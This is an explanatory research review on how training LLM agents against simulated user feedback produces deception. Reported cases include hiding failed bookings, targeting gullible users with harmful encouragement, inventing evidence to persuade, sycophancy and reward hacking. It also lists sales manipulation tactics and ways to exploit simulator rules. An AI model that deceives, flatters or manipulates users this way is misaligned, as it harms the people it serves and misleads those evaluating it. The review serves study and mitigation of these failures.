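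### A booking assistant that learned to lie

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In four settings, they used simulated approval to reward Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training.

| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the model learned |
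|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a strong urge, such as to gamble or steal | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Asks for a flight, table, hotel room or ticket | To hide that the booking had failed |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

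In each round of training, the model talked with simulated users, and a second model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues counted the top sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), makes replies from the first group more likely and replies from the second less likely. The updated model then started the next round. Before training, the model mostly behaved well, with some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

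In the booking setting, a simulated user might want three tickets to *Hamilton* as an anniversary present. The agent asks for the date and theatre, then sends the order to a booking tool. The tool always returns an error that the user can't see, such as a failed database connection. If the agent reports the error, the user tends to give a poor rating. If the agent says the tickets are booked, the user has no reason to doubt it and gives a good rating.

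The agent can learn this without any plan to deceive. Suppose 5% of its early replies happen to gloss over the error and these get the highest ratings. Only 6.25% of conversations earn a thumbs-up, so the evasive ones would make up 80% of the examples that training reinforces. The trained agent hid the error by claiming the booking had succeeded, trying to talk the user out of going (for example, because of the weather in New York), or continuing to ask for details as if it had never tried to book.

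A more realistic simulator would not remove this shortcut, because real customers can't see the tool's output either. They may give a thumbs-up long before they arrive at the theatre and find they have no tickets.

### Targeting a small minority

Nobody in the booking setting can see the error, so every user is equally easy to deceive. Users in the therapy setting probably differ more, because many people would object to a chatbot that encouraged them to drink or steal. Williams and colleagues therefore divided those users into a "gameable" group, which gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and a group that did not. The agent could read a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone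 else appropriate advice.

The agent can learn to target gameable users even when their profiles don't mention gullibility. In one version the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the agent learned to encourage the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the original profiles. In another version the conversations began identically, so the agent had to tell the groups apart from what users said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Half of the users in these tests were gameable, so the tests do not show that 2% would be enough when the clues are weaker.

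Harm to so few people is hard to find. If 2% of users are gameable, a developer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, did not reveal the problem either, since the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

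### Whether the result was built in

Williams and colleagues deliberately included simulated users that the agent could game. They told a model to reward harmful encouragement, gave the agent a visible clue about which users would do this, and made the booking tool fail every time. In the advice setting, users who made the harmful choice went on to have a good experience, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. Because the experimenters planted the weakness that training found, developers may learn little from these results about chatbots used by real people.

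They reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. For that purpose, a few real users giving exploitable feedback would be enough. They think this is likely, because people enjoy having their opinions confirmed, give ratings before the long-term effects appear, and don't see everything a chatbot does. Training on real users would have been costly and possibly unethical, so they point instead to a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating them.

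The reply is most convincing for the booking assistant, because tools do fail and customers can't see the error messages. It is less convincing for the therapy setting. Training can teach a model to identify and target a small group of users if they exist, give such ratings and are recognisable, but it is unknown whether 2% of real users meet those conditions. The effect is at least not limited to one model, since Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

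### Agents trained to sell and persuade

In later experiments, dishonesty increased even when nobody told the simulated audience to be gullible. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models on the version that most of the audience preferred. The models were instructed to stay faithful to the product description, biography or news article.

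El and Zou report relative increases in harmful content of up to 188.6%. The underlying rates, which GPT-4o estimated by checking the texts, give a better idea of the size of the effect. The table covers models that were also trained to predict the audience's comments.

| Share of texts with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
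| Populist campaign language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Invented figures in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Invented figures in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Most rates rose, but usually by a few percentage points or less. Qwen's misleading sales pitches, for example, rose from about 9 to 13 in a test set of 1,024. The simulated customers preferred Qwen's new pitches to its old ones only 50.5% of the time, so the extra false claims brought it almost no additional sales. The offences also varied in seriousness. One post with an invented figure said a bombing had killed 80 people, while the article said at least 78.

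When El and Zou replaced the characters with profiles that gave only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a town, populist language and misleading sales claims still increased on average. Invented figures in campaign statements did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The direction of the effect therefore depends partly on the simulated audience.

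That experiment used single messages. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger rise with agents that hold a conversation. The agent plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and tries to persuade a juror, played by another model. The agent gets a fixed list of evidence, so a checking model can compare each of its claims with the list. The juror gives a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges, and the reward is the total rise in that probability plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Wei and colleagues trained two Qwen models with GRPO on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100.

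A stubborn juror started at a probability of 0.1, so the largest possible rise was 0.9. Over 100 training steps, the average rise grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Over the same steps, invented evidence increased from about one claim per case to more than six. The agents also invented more when they sold a house or gave nutrition advice, although they had not trained on those tasks.

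A more sceptical juror made the problem worse. The smaller model gave false information in 73% of cases after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training with the sceptical one. Making a credulous simulated user more sceptical is therefore a poor fix on its own, because the agent may respond by inventing stronger evidence.

Some of the invented claims may be mistakes. Wei and colleagues showed the models false claims from earlier conversations and asked whether the claims were true. As training went on, the models accepted more of the same false claims. They also made more errors when still playing the prosecutor. An agent can therefore mislead a juror partly because it has become worse at telling which claims the evidence supports.

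The same tendency appears in bargaining. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training either the buyer or the seller for its own gain made it a stronger bargainer and a less honest one, even though the training did not specifically reward deception and penalized drifting from the original model. Similarly, the buyer trained by Liu and colleagues paid $30 after falsely claiming that it could go no higher.

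### Whether the tactics work on people

The evidence of deception in the studies by Williams, El and Wei and their colleagues came from simulated users and judges. El and Zou also tested one of their models, Llama, with people. They showed 49 pairs of product descriptions, one written before training and one after, and asked which would make a person more likely to buy. The 38 participants who passed attention checks preferred the description written after training in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in simulation.

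So what the model learned from simulated customers also appealed to real people. The test does not show that false claims persuaded them, because at the rate in the table, only one or two of the 49 new descriptions would have contained a misleading claim, far too few to explain the result. The participants also bought nothing, so they could not find out whether a product matched its description.

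Data from actual sales suggest that pressure often works less well on people than on simulators. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified this message and the real one. Among customers who did not buy, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time and real customers 45% of the time.

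An agent rewarded for keeping customers interested would therefore learn to pitch too much. But Chen did not train such an agent, and the simulator produced almost no false purchases, so an agent rewarded only for completed sales might be less affected. Many real customers (the 45%) also keep considering an offer after a pitch, and the data do not show whether those who then bought were glad they did.

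Other evidence comes from chatbots trained on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of models trained to earn "Love" reactions. Users gave more "Love" reactions, especially in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models' tone also became more positive and bubbly, and the most heavily trained version began ending conversations unnecessarily, which the developers regard as reward hacking.

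In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The model became noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says that this reward and several other changes may each have contributed, so the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says more broadly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

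These cases show that real people's approval can reward the wrong behaviour. None of them involves an agent that learned a deception from simulated users and then used it successfully on real ones. This could plausibly happen, particularly with lies such as the false booking, which people have no better way to detect than the simulator does, but it is still a conjecture.

### Training against deception

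To limit harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed two collections of examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

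Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter. One scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2, and another used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. The booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking instead. GPT-4o-mini missed much of this, although the conversations it read included the failed tool call and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

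Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, put a measure of deception into the reward. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, depends on how far the listener ends up from the truth:

misalignment = (distance from truth at the end − distance from truth at the start) / number of the agent's messages

Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and the buyer initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to both "large" and "has a garage". The total distance from the truth is 1.0. If the seller describes the house as "quite spacious" and the buyer's probability for "large" rises to 0.9, the distance becomes 1.4. Averaged over the seller's two messages, this increase of 0.4 gives a misalignment of 0.2. The measure can detect statements that are vague or literally true but misleading, which a count of false sentences would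 miss.

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, and at between 0.58 and 0.74 with four older measures. Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
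| Standard chatbot version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained on a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| PPO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The last model's reported reduction of 77.6% is relative to the standard chatbot. Its task reward is also about a quarter lower, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice. Honesty may not fully explain the lower reward, since the model rewarded only for the task scored just as low. The filtered conversations gave a smaller improvement without lowering the task reward.

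A language model estimated the simulated buyer's beliefs, and its estimates were used for both the training reward and the final score. The agent may therefore have learned in part to get high scores from that model. Human ratings of the trained agent's conversations would help show whether it did, but the paper reports none.

Wei and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misleading or coercive tactic in a conversation. The 8-billion-parameter model then used 55.3% fewer of these tactics, but the juror's average shift towards conviction grew by only 26.0%, whereas it had more than doubled with the original reward. When the model first trained on honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, it used 60.5% fewer of the tactics and its persuasion improved by 48.5%. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced misleading claims. Here too, a single model applied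 the penalty, measured the result and played the juror.

Two gentler methods had no lasting effect. Telling the agent which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded during training, and the agent sometimes used a tactic it had just listed as forbidden in its reasoning. Teaching the agent to recognise invented evidence made it almost perfect at doing so, but it used about as many bad tactics as before because they still increased its reward.

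### Whether simulated users teach agents to ignore people

The forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026) raises a different worry, that poorly designed simulated users teach agents to disregard what the user wants. Its main example is a coding agent that can't finish a task honestly. A good engineer would say so, but in a training task with no simulated user, the agent has nobody to tell, so stopping never earns a reward. If other tasks reward stopping only when the problem shows up early, the agent learns to give up early or not at all. And if the companies that supply training tasks disagree about when an agent should ask, refuse or give up, the agent has no general rule to learn and may fall back on completing the task by any means, including cheating.

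The author admits having no direct evidence that simulated users are inconsistent in this way. One step of the argument has some support, since agents in experiments by Qian and colleagues learned to avoid clarifying questions that earned no immediate reward. But training on simulated users does not generally make an agent worse at serving people. The same researchers' trained agent did better with people in two guessing games, and people preferred the writing assistant that Suh and colleagues had trained with a learned simulator.

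The therapy chatbot identified the 2% of users who would reward bad advice, so it is not an example of this kind of indifference either. It acted against those users' interests because the reward measured their approval, and a perfectly consistent simulator would have led to the same result.

Researchers could test the forum argument directly by training three copies of an agent on the same tasks: one without simulated users, one with simulators that all follow the same rule about when to stop and ask, and one with simulators that follow conflicting rules. They would then give each copy impossible tasks from an unfamiliar source and count how often it reported the problem and how often it cheated. If the third copy cheated more than the second, that would support the claim about inconsistency. If only the first copy cheated more, the cause would be training without simulated users.

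## How a simulator can reason about mental states and context before it replies

A role-playing simulator usually reads the agent's message and replies straight away. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes it easy to manipulate, whereas people who get a sales call first work out what the caller wants and what they want themselves. Their simulator, UserLM-R1, which they developed at Meituan and four universities, writes private reasoning before each reply, including scores for the simulated customer's trust, emotion, patience and participation, and a decision on whether to stay on the line. In their tasks the agent starts the conversation, so the simulated customer often hasn't asked for anything and has less reason to cooperate than someone who wants a refund.

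### What the simulator knows about its customer

The static profile includes a person's income, health, and typical weekdays and weekends. One profile describes a 27-year-old journalist in Beijing who talks fast and at length and has little patience. The daily schedule rates how willing the person is to take a call at different times, from "high" to "zero", where the person hangs up immediately. Each entry also includes what has just happened to the person, what they are doing now, and what they have to do next. The same customer can therefore react differently right after a four-hour meeting than on a free evening.

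Zhang and colleagues made these profiles from AlignX, a collection of preferences drawn from Reddit posts. They sampled 100,000 entries and kept 92,382 after removing duplicates. Many lacked basic details, so GPT-4o filled these in from lists of permitted options and gave the people Chinese names, jobs and home towns. The profiles are varied, but the people are invented, and nothing in this process makes them resemble Meituan's customers.

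The dynamic profile has four parts.

| Part | What it contains | When a model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | What the customer remembers about the situation | Before the conversation |
| Concerns | What matters most to the customer, and what matters less | At the first reply, then unchanged |
| Decision policy | Concerns already discussed, the main issue, the next step, and whether to end the call | At every reply |
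| State | Trust, emotion, patience and participation | At every reply |

The memory connects the person to the call. In one example, a woman who works in e-commerce clicked on a colleague's link to a software tool last week and left her phone number. GPT-4o writes the memory to suit both the static profile and the agent's procedure, so developers can reuse a person with a new agent without redesigning the profile by hand.

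Zhang and colleagues based their procedures on the 30 business scenarios that Xu and colleagues had built for testing telephone agents. They removed the details of particular customers, expanded the set to 450, and paired profiles with procedures to make 1,440 tasks. The tasks can include at most 1,440 of the roughly 90,000 profiles, so the size of the profile collection overstates the variety of customers in the tasks.

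The list of concerns stays the same throughout the call to prevent goal drift. An agent can answer a customer's worry about hidden fees, but it shouldn't be able to remove that worry from the list. Real customers, however, sometimes think of a new objection halfway through a call.

### Five steps before each reply

Zhang and colleagues divide the reasoning into five tasks. Their example with the e-commerce worker shows what each task contributes. In it, the agent offers her a year of the software for 99 yuan instead of 999, and says that only two places are left and the offer ends at midnight.

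1. **Recognise the agent's intent.** The reasoning identifies the two places and the deadline as a way to rush the customer, and notes that a 90% discount makes no business sense.
2. **Organise the customer's concerns.** She wants to know whether the offer is real, and the agent hasn't shown that it is.
3. **Plan the next action.** The simulator chooses a question that the agent's sales script probably doesn't cover.
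4. **Update the state.** Patience falls from +2 to +1, trust from +1 to 0 and emotion from +1 to 0. Participation is at +2 because the offer has made her curious.
5. **Adjust the tone.** The profile describes someone lively who likes a bargain, so the reply begins with "Wow!"

The simulated user then says the price is outrageous and asks whether a scam is involved. The simulator updates the state in its reasoning before choosing the final strategy, so the new values can influence the reply.

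The simulator reasons from several parts of the profile. The simulated user's personality makes her receptive to a discount, but her job gives her a reason to doubt this one. A simulator that used only her personality might have accepted the offer immediately.

### Carrying the state forward and hanging up

A language model doesn't retain a level of trust between replies unless the level appears somewhere in its input. An ordinary simulator has to infer the customer's attitude each time from the conversation so far (H) and the agent's latest message (y). UserLM-R1 (u) also reads the static profile s and the current dynamic profile d, and it produces reasoning r along with the reply x:

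(rₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₁) ~ u(s, dₜ, Hₜ, yₜ)

The software extracts the updated dynamic profile dₜ₊₁ from this output and puts it into the input for the next turn. If earlier pressure has lowered trust to −1, the next round of reasoning starts from −1, though a polite message may raise it again. Mistakes also carry over, so a simulator that becomes too trusting in one turn is more likely to be too trusting in the next.

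At each turn, the simulator also checks a set of conditions for hanging up, and can end the conversation by sending a special marker. In the software example, it finds no reason to leave yet. In another example, the simulator plays a nurse who has just finished a night shift, and the agent calls her and gets her hospital and years of service wrong. Her patience and participation are both at −3, so the simulator corrects the mistakes, says it will check the details itself, and moves to end the call.

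### Training the simulator

Zhang and colleagues first trained the simulator on generated conversations that included the reasoning. This is supervised learning, in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs. Training minimises

L = −Σ log u(rₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₁ | I, s, dₜ, Hₜ, yₜ)

where I is the instruction to play a user, and the sum covers every reply in the training conversations. The loss for a token is about 0.69 if the model gives it a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if the model gives it 90%. Because r is in the formula, the model has to learn the reasoning as well as the reply.

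Imitation alone teaches the simulator to stay close to its examples, although a customer could sensibly answer most messages in many ways. The second stage therefore trains the simulator itself with GRPO. The simulator writes eight replies for each situation, with only a weak penalty (a coefficient of 0.001) for drifting from its starting point.

One part of the reward checks the format. The output must separate thinking from the answer and contain the required fields of the dynamic profile, and it loses points if the reasoning is too short. The other part is an average over a set of rubrics, which are written criteria for scoring:

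R = (1/|C|) Σₘ Cₘ(r, x)

Here |C| is the number of rubrics. They cover four qualities:

- **Consistency** asks whether the reply suits the profile and sounds like natural speech.
- **Reasoning** covers how well the simulator manages its goals, whether its state changes make sense, and whether it thinks in depth instead of filling in a template.
- **Agreement** checks that the reply carries out the strategy in the reasoning.
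- **Strategy** rewards spotting a trap and taking the initiative against it.

The agreement score addresses a fault that reasoning alone doesn't remove. When Zhang and colleagues gave the software offer to DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, its reasoning identified the sales tactic but treated 99 yuan as little to lose, and its reply asked for one of the two places. Suppose such an output scores 0.8 for consistency and reasoning but 0.2 for agreement and strategy. It would average 0.5, compared with 0.8 for an output whose reply reflected the suspicion in its reasoning and which scored 0.8 on all four.

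Many real customers might also decide to risk 99 yuan. None of the four scores compares the reply with what a person said in the same situation, and the strategy score favours customers who resist. Training can therefore produce a simulator that is harder to persuade than the people it represents. An agent trained against it might learn to give up on offers that real customers would have accepted.

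The reasoning has the same limitation because it came from generated conversations. *TRACER* (2026) starts from real customer messages and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 add a probable reason and an intention level from 0 to 5, but describes the reason as a proxy for the customer's private thoughts. Phan and colleagues instead use people's self-reported reasons.

### A false deadline, with and without a state

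In a hypothetical example, a seller phones a simulated customer to offer home internet at €29 a month and says the price ends at six tonight. The deadline is false, but the customer cannot find that out. The customer is mainly concerned about the cost of installation. On a scale from −3 to +3, trust and emotion start at 0, patience at +2 and participation at +1. To keep the comparison simple, the seller sends the same four messages to both simulators.

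| Seller's message | Trust, emotion, patience, participation | Reply with a tracked state | Possible reply without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's €29 a month, but only until six tonight." | 0, 0, +2, +1 | "What does installation cost?" | "That sounds good. What does installation cost?" |
| "The price ends at six. Shall I sign you up?" | −1, 0, +1, +1 | "You haven't told me what installation costs." | "I don't want to miss it. Is installation included?" |
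| "We should hurry. It ends at six." | −2, −1, 0, 0 | "Email me the full price and I'll read it tomorrow." | "I understand. €29 is a good price." |
| "This is your last chance before six." | −3, −2, −2, −3 | "Then I'll do without it. Goodbye." | "All right, sign me up." |

Before the third reply, the simulator's reasoning would include the fact that the seller has given the same deadline three times and still hasn't answered the question. Each repetition then makes a sale less likely. An agent trained with this customer would earn nothing from the fourth message, and would earn more reward in rollouts where it gave the cost of installation. With the other simulator, repeating the deadline earns the full reward.

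A simulator without a tracked state could also refuse, since it can read the earlier messages. But it isn't instructed to keep track of them, and the habits of a helpful chatbot make it likely to move the conversation along.

Telling a simulator that it may lose interest doesn't solve this. Chen gave simulated customers of the matchmaking service permission to be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. On average, they had seemed closer to buying than the real customers, and this bias fell to about a fifth of its previous size. But they also became too reluctant when playing eventual buyers, so they still exaggerated the interest of non-buyers relative to buyers by nearly as much as before. A useful simulator needs to lose patience with the right sellers for the right reasons. Tracked states offer a way to do this, but Chen did not test them.

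The simulated customer in the example never discovers that the deadline is false. It leaves because the seller keeps pressing and ignores its question. If the seller had said that installation was free and mentioned the deadline once, the customer might have signed up before six.

### How far one message can change the state

In UserLM-R1, the model sets how much each value changes, and the direction can be surprising. When the caller got the nurse's details wrong, the simulator's trust rose from −2 to −1 because its reasoning attributed the mistake to carelessness rather than a scam. A person might reason that way, but an agent could benefit from a simulator that generates innocent explanations too readily.

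Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, put limits on these changes. Their simulator, Cog-Sim, tracks beliefs, desires and intentions, each with a strength from 0 to 4. A language model proposes how a message should change them, and a program then applies fixed limits. The program uses a theory from psychology that people are persuaded either by the content of an argument or by surface cues such as urgency and authority. It compares two scores:

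argument score = η × relevance × quality of the argument

cue score = (1 − η) × strength of the cue

η is the simulated user's tendency to think arguments through. Low, medium and high ratings count as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If η is 0.5, a deadline with medium relevance, a weak argument and a strong cue gets an argument score of 0.05 and a cue score of 0.40, so the program treats it as a cue. Even if the user accepts it, the deadline can raise a belief by only 0.3 and an intention by only 0.6, while a good argument could raise them by 1.0 and 0.8.

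The limits apply to each message separately, so the effects of repeated claims can still add up. If the user accepts the deadline each time, three repetitions could raise the intention to buy by as much as 1.8 on the four-point scale. The program needs another rule that gives repeated claims less weight or counts them against the agent.

In a test with Cog-Sim playing the seller, a judge model scored the seller's concessions from 0 to 3 as the buyer's offer improved. The average score rose from 0.23 when the buyer made no offer to 2.01 at the full price, and changed somewhat at the offers in between. The scores of three prompted simulators changed sharply only at the full price. This suggests that tracking a state can make a simulator's replies change more gradually, but the judge didn't compare the replies with people's. Ma and colleagues say the state changes still need calibrating with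 human data and the states are not reliable estimates of what real users think.

A list of fixed rules leaves the model less freedom. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses such a list for the simulated customers that test its car-sales agents. Each customer has scores for willingness, trust and patience, and the rules add or subtract points according to what the agent does. The table gives five of the 18 rules.

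| Agent's behaviour | Willingness | Trust | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the customer's main question concretely | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Admits uncertainty and offers to check | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Invents urgency or a false "lowest price" | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Makes the same push for three or more turns with nothing new | −0.04 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Asks for contact details again after a clear refusal | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

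Their average customer starts with scores of 0.41 for willingness, 0.52 for trust and 0.54 for patience. Under the rules for urgency and repetition alone, three false deadlines would reduce trust to 0.07, patience to 0.49 and willingness to 0.37. A second set of limits restricts how much one message can change a score. For example, trust can't fall by more than 0.20 or rise by more than 0.12 in one turn. The scores are then included in the input for the next turn. Hanging up ends the call immediately.

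Fixed rules are easier to inspect than free reasoning, but an agent can learn to exploit them too. A false deadline lowers trust by 0.15, and an agent could restore all of it by offering three times to check something, even if it never checked anything. This exploit can't have shaped the agents trained by Wang, Cai and colleagues if these simulated customers were used only in testing, but it would be a risk for developers who used the same rules in training.

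*Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) connects the state to the customer's reasons for hesitating. The simulated user has hidden concerns, each unresolved, partly addressed or resolved. Its willingness rises meaningfully only when the agent makes progress on a concern, and it accepts an offer only if the agent has dealt with enough of them. A seller who repeated the deadline would gain almost nothing, because the cost of installation would remain unresolved. But if the simulator has no other source of information, a false statement that installation is free could resolve that concern as easily as a true one.

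### Which shortcuts this can close

Reasoning about the customer's trust and patience works best against an agent that wins by repetition or open pressure. The simulator can recognise the pressure from the conversation alone and respond by refusing or by ending the conversation, which also stops the agent from wearing the customer down.

Reasoning before replying may also reduce leaks, because the simulator can plan what to reveal. However, Zhang and colleagues don't mention keeping facts private when they describe their rubrics. The reasoning may contain a customer's budget or lowest acceptable offer, so the software has to remove it, along with the updated profile, before passing the reply to the agent.

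Predictability is harder to remove. A simulated user can answer the same question differently depending on its level of trust, which makes a memorised script less reliable. But if certain phrases always raise trust, the agent can learn to use them before making a false claim.

Judging claims about the outside world remains the largest gap. UserLM-R1 could correct the nurse's details because they were in its profile, and it could doubt the 99-yuan offer because the discount was so extreme. A smaller discount with a false deadline might have looked ordinary, as might a false booking confirmation like those in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

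Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles lack long-term memory. Real customers can use such memory to detect some lies. For example, a person who hears that an offer ends tonight, then gets the same offer a week later, learns not to trust the seller's deadlines. A simulated customer with no memory of earlier calls can't learn this, and if the agent is rewarded call by call, its reward doesn't penalize lies that a customer would discover only later.

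Developers could give the simulated customer something to check, such as a page with the seller's current prices or a bank balance that shows whether a refund has arrived. They could also keep the facts outside the simulator. Wang, Cai and colleagues instruct their simulated customers not to accuse the agent of lying just because it lacks information. After the call, a separate auditor compares what the agent said about the car with the facts the agent had been given. If training penalized the false statements such an auditor found, the agent could lose reward for a lie even when the customer believed it.

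## Whether reasoning simulators resist manipulation and train better agents

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tracking a customer's mental state prevents agents from manipulating the simulator through shortcuts. For that to be true, the simulator must resist manipulative messages, and agents trained with it must send fewer of them. They test the simulator in detail and the agents much more briefly.

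### Eleven ways to trick a customer

To test the simulator, they defined eleven tactics, drawing on real frauds.

| Tactic | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Vague assurance | Says "rest assured" instead of giving the contract terms |
| Time pressure | Says that today is the last day |
| Hidden costs | Buries extra fees in long sentences |
| Upselling | Calls the price gap to a more expensive plan negligible |
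| Forced bundling | Presents an unwanted extra as compulsory, citing rules that don't exist |
| Conditional consent | Agrees, then adds a condition such as a deposit |
| Wrong personal details | Misstates a fact about the customer, such as the surname |
| Change of attitude | Turns suddenly from warm to cold |
| Appeal to authority | Cites an invented expert or celebrity |
| Broken rhythm | Jumps between topics to confuse the customer |
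| Stalling | Repeats questions and delays until the customer gives in |

A keyword search found the 20 customer profiles that best suited each tactic. GPT-4o wrote a conversation for each profile and decided where to put the trap, and human experts then corrected the 220 conversations. The simulator being tested writes the customer's reply to the trap, and GPT-4o scores that reply.

The strategy score is the most relevant here. To score well, the customer must notice the trap and take the initiative, for example by asking a counter-question, exposing a contradiction or setting a condition. GPT-4o also scores the quality of the reasoning, how well the reply fits the profile, whether it follows from the reasoning, and how robotic it sounds.

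Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method to Qwen3-8B one at a time.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Strategy score |
|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 38.3 |
| With ordinary reasoning | 48.7 |
| With the five-step reasoning procedure | 53.5 |
| After training on example conversations | 56.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.0 |

Almost half of the improvement came from switching on Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode. The five-step procedure added 4.7 points, and the two stages of training added another 6.5. The paper describes the procedure's gains as larger than those from ordinary reasoning, but on this score they were less than half as large. Updating trust and patience is only one of the five steps, and no tested version omitted it, so that step's contribution is unknown.

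The 32-billion-parameter version of UserLM-R1 scored 74.5, compared with 59.1 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 57.2 for DeepSeek-R1 and 52.9 for Qwen3-32B with ordinary reasoning. Two models built for role-play, CharacterGLM and Xingchen, scored 34.0 and 38.3. UserLM-R1-32B also had the highest overall score for each of the eleven tactics. However, the small version of UserLM-R1 was barely ahead of Gemini. The general models in the comparison date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

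GPT-4o both wrote and graded the test, but three human raters agreed with its verdict, which makes the result more credible. They preferred UserLM-R1-32B's replies to Gemini's in 142 cases, rated 40 as ties and preferred Gemini's in 38. The paper reports 168 wins, 20 ties and 42 losses for UserLM-R1-32B against DeepSeek-R1. Those numbers add up to 230 instead of 220, but UserLM-R1-32B would still be well ahead after correcting an error of ten.

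### A repair bill and a 90% discount

In one test conversation, the customer is a food delivery rider in Shenzhen who can't take orders because of a broken phone screen. A repair shop quotes 280 yuan for the screen, 50 for labour and 30 for waterproof adhesive, and says all three are mandatory. It also offers a "free" screen protector for 40 yuan, which brings the total to 400.

Qwen3-32B checked that the items added up to 400 yuan and accepted the price. Gemini-2.5-Flash and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 also accepted it. DeepSeek-R1 objected to paying for something free and asked to have it removed. UserLM-R1 asked which parts of the 400 yuan were absolutely necessary.

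Asking that question is a sensible response to the bill, but accepting the bill isn't necessarily a failure. The shop had stated the total, and the rider was losing income by the minute. A real person might have known the bill was padded and paid it anyway to get back to work.

The second case is the 99-yuan software offer. Of the five models, only UserLM-R1 questioned it. Qwen3-32B and Gemini-2.5-Flash took the customer's impulsive personality to mean she would buy at once. DeepSeek-R1 asked for a place even though it had called the sales pitch "way too obvious" in its reasoning.

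A simulator can therefore recognise a tactic without resisting it. A developer who read only DeepSeek-R1's reasoning would have thought this customer was safe from manipulation. A tracked state could mislead a developer in the same way, since the customer's trust score can be low even when its reply accepts the offer. Overall, UserLM-R1-32B's replies agree better with its reasoning, scoring 92.6 compared with 83.0 for DeepSeek-R1.

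### Results over whole conversations

UserLM-R1's advantage over DeepSeek-R1 disappears in complete conversations. Zhang and colleagues ran 120 tasks from their general collection, which they had not designed around traps, and had GPT-4o score each conversation as a whole.

| Simulator | Playing the role | Interaction | Progress towards goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-R1-32B | 95.2 | 46.1 | 57.5 | 73.49 |
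| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.3 | 58.8 | 46.9 | 73.56 |
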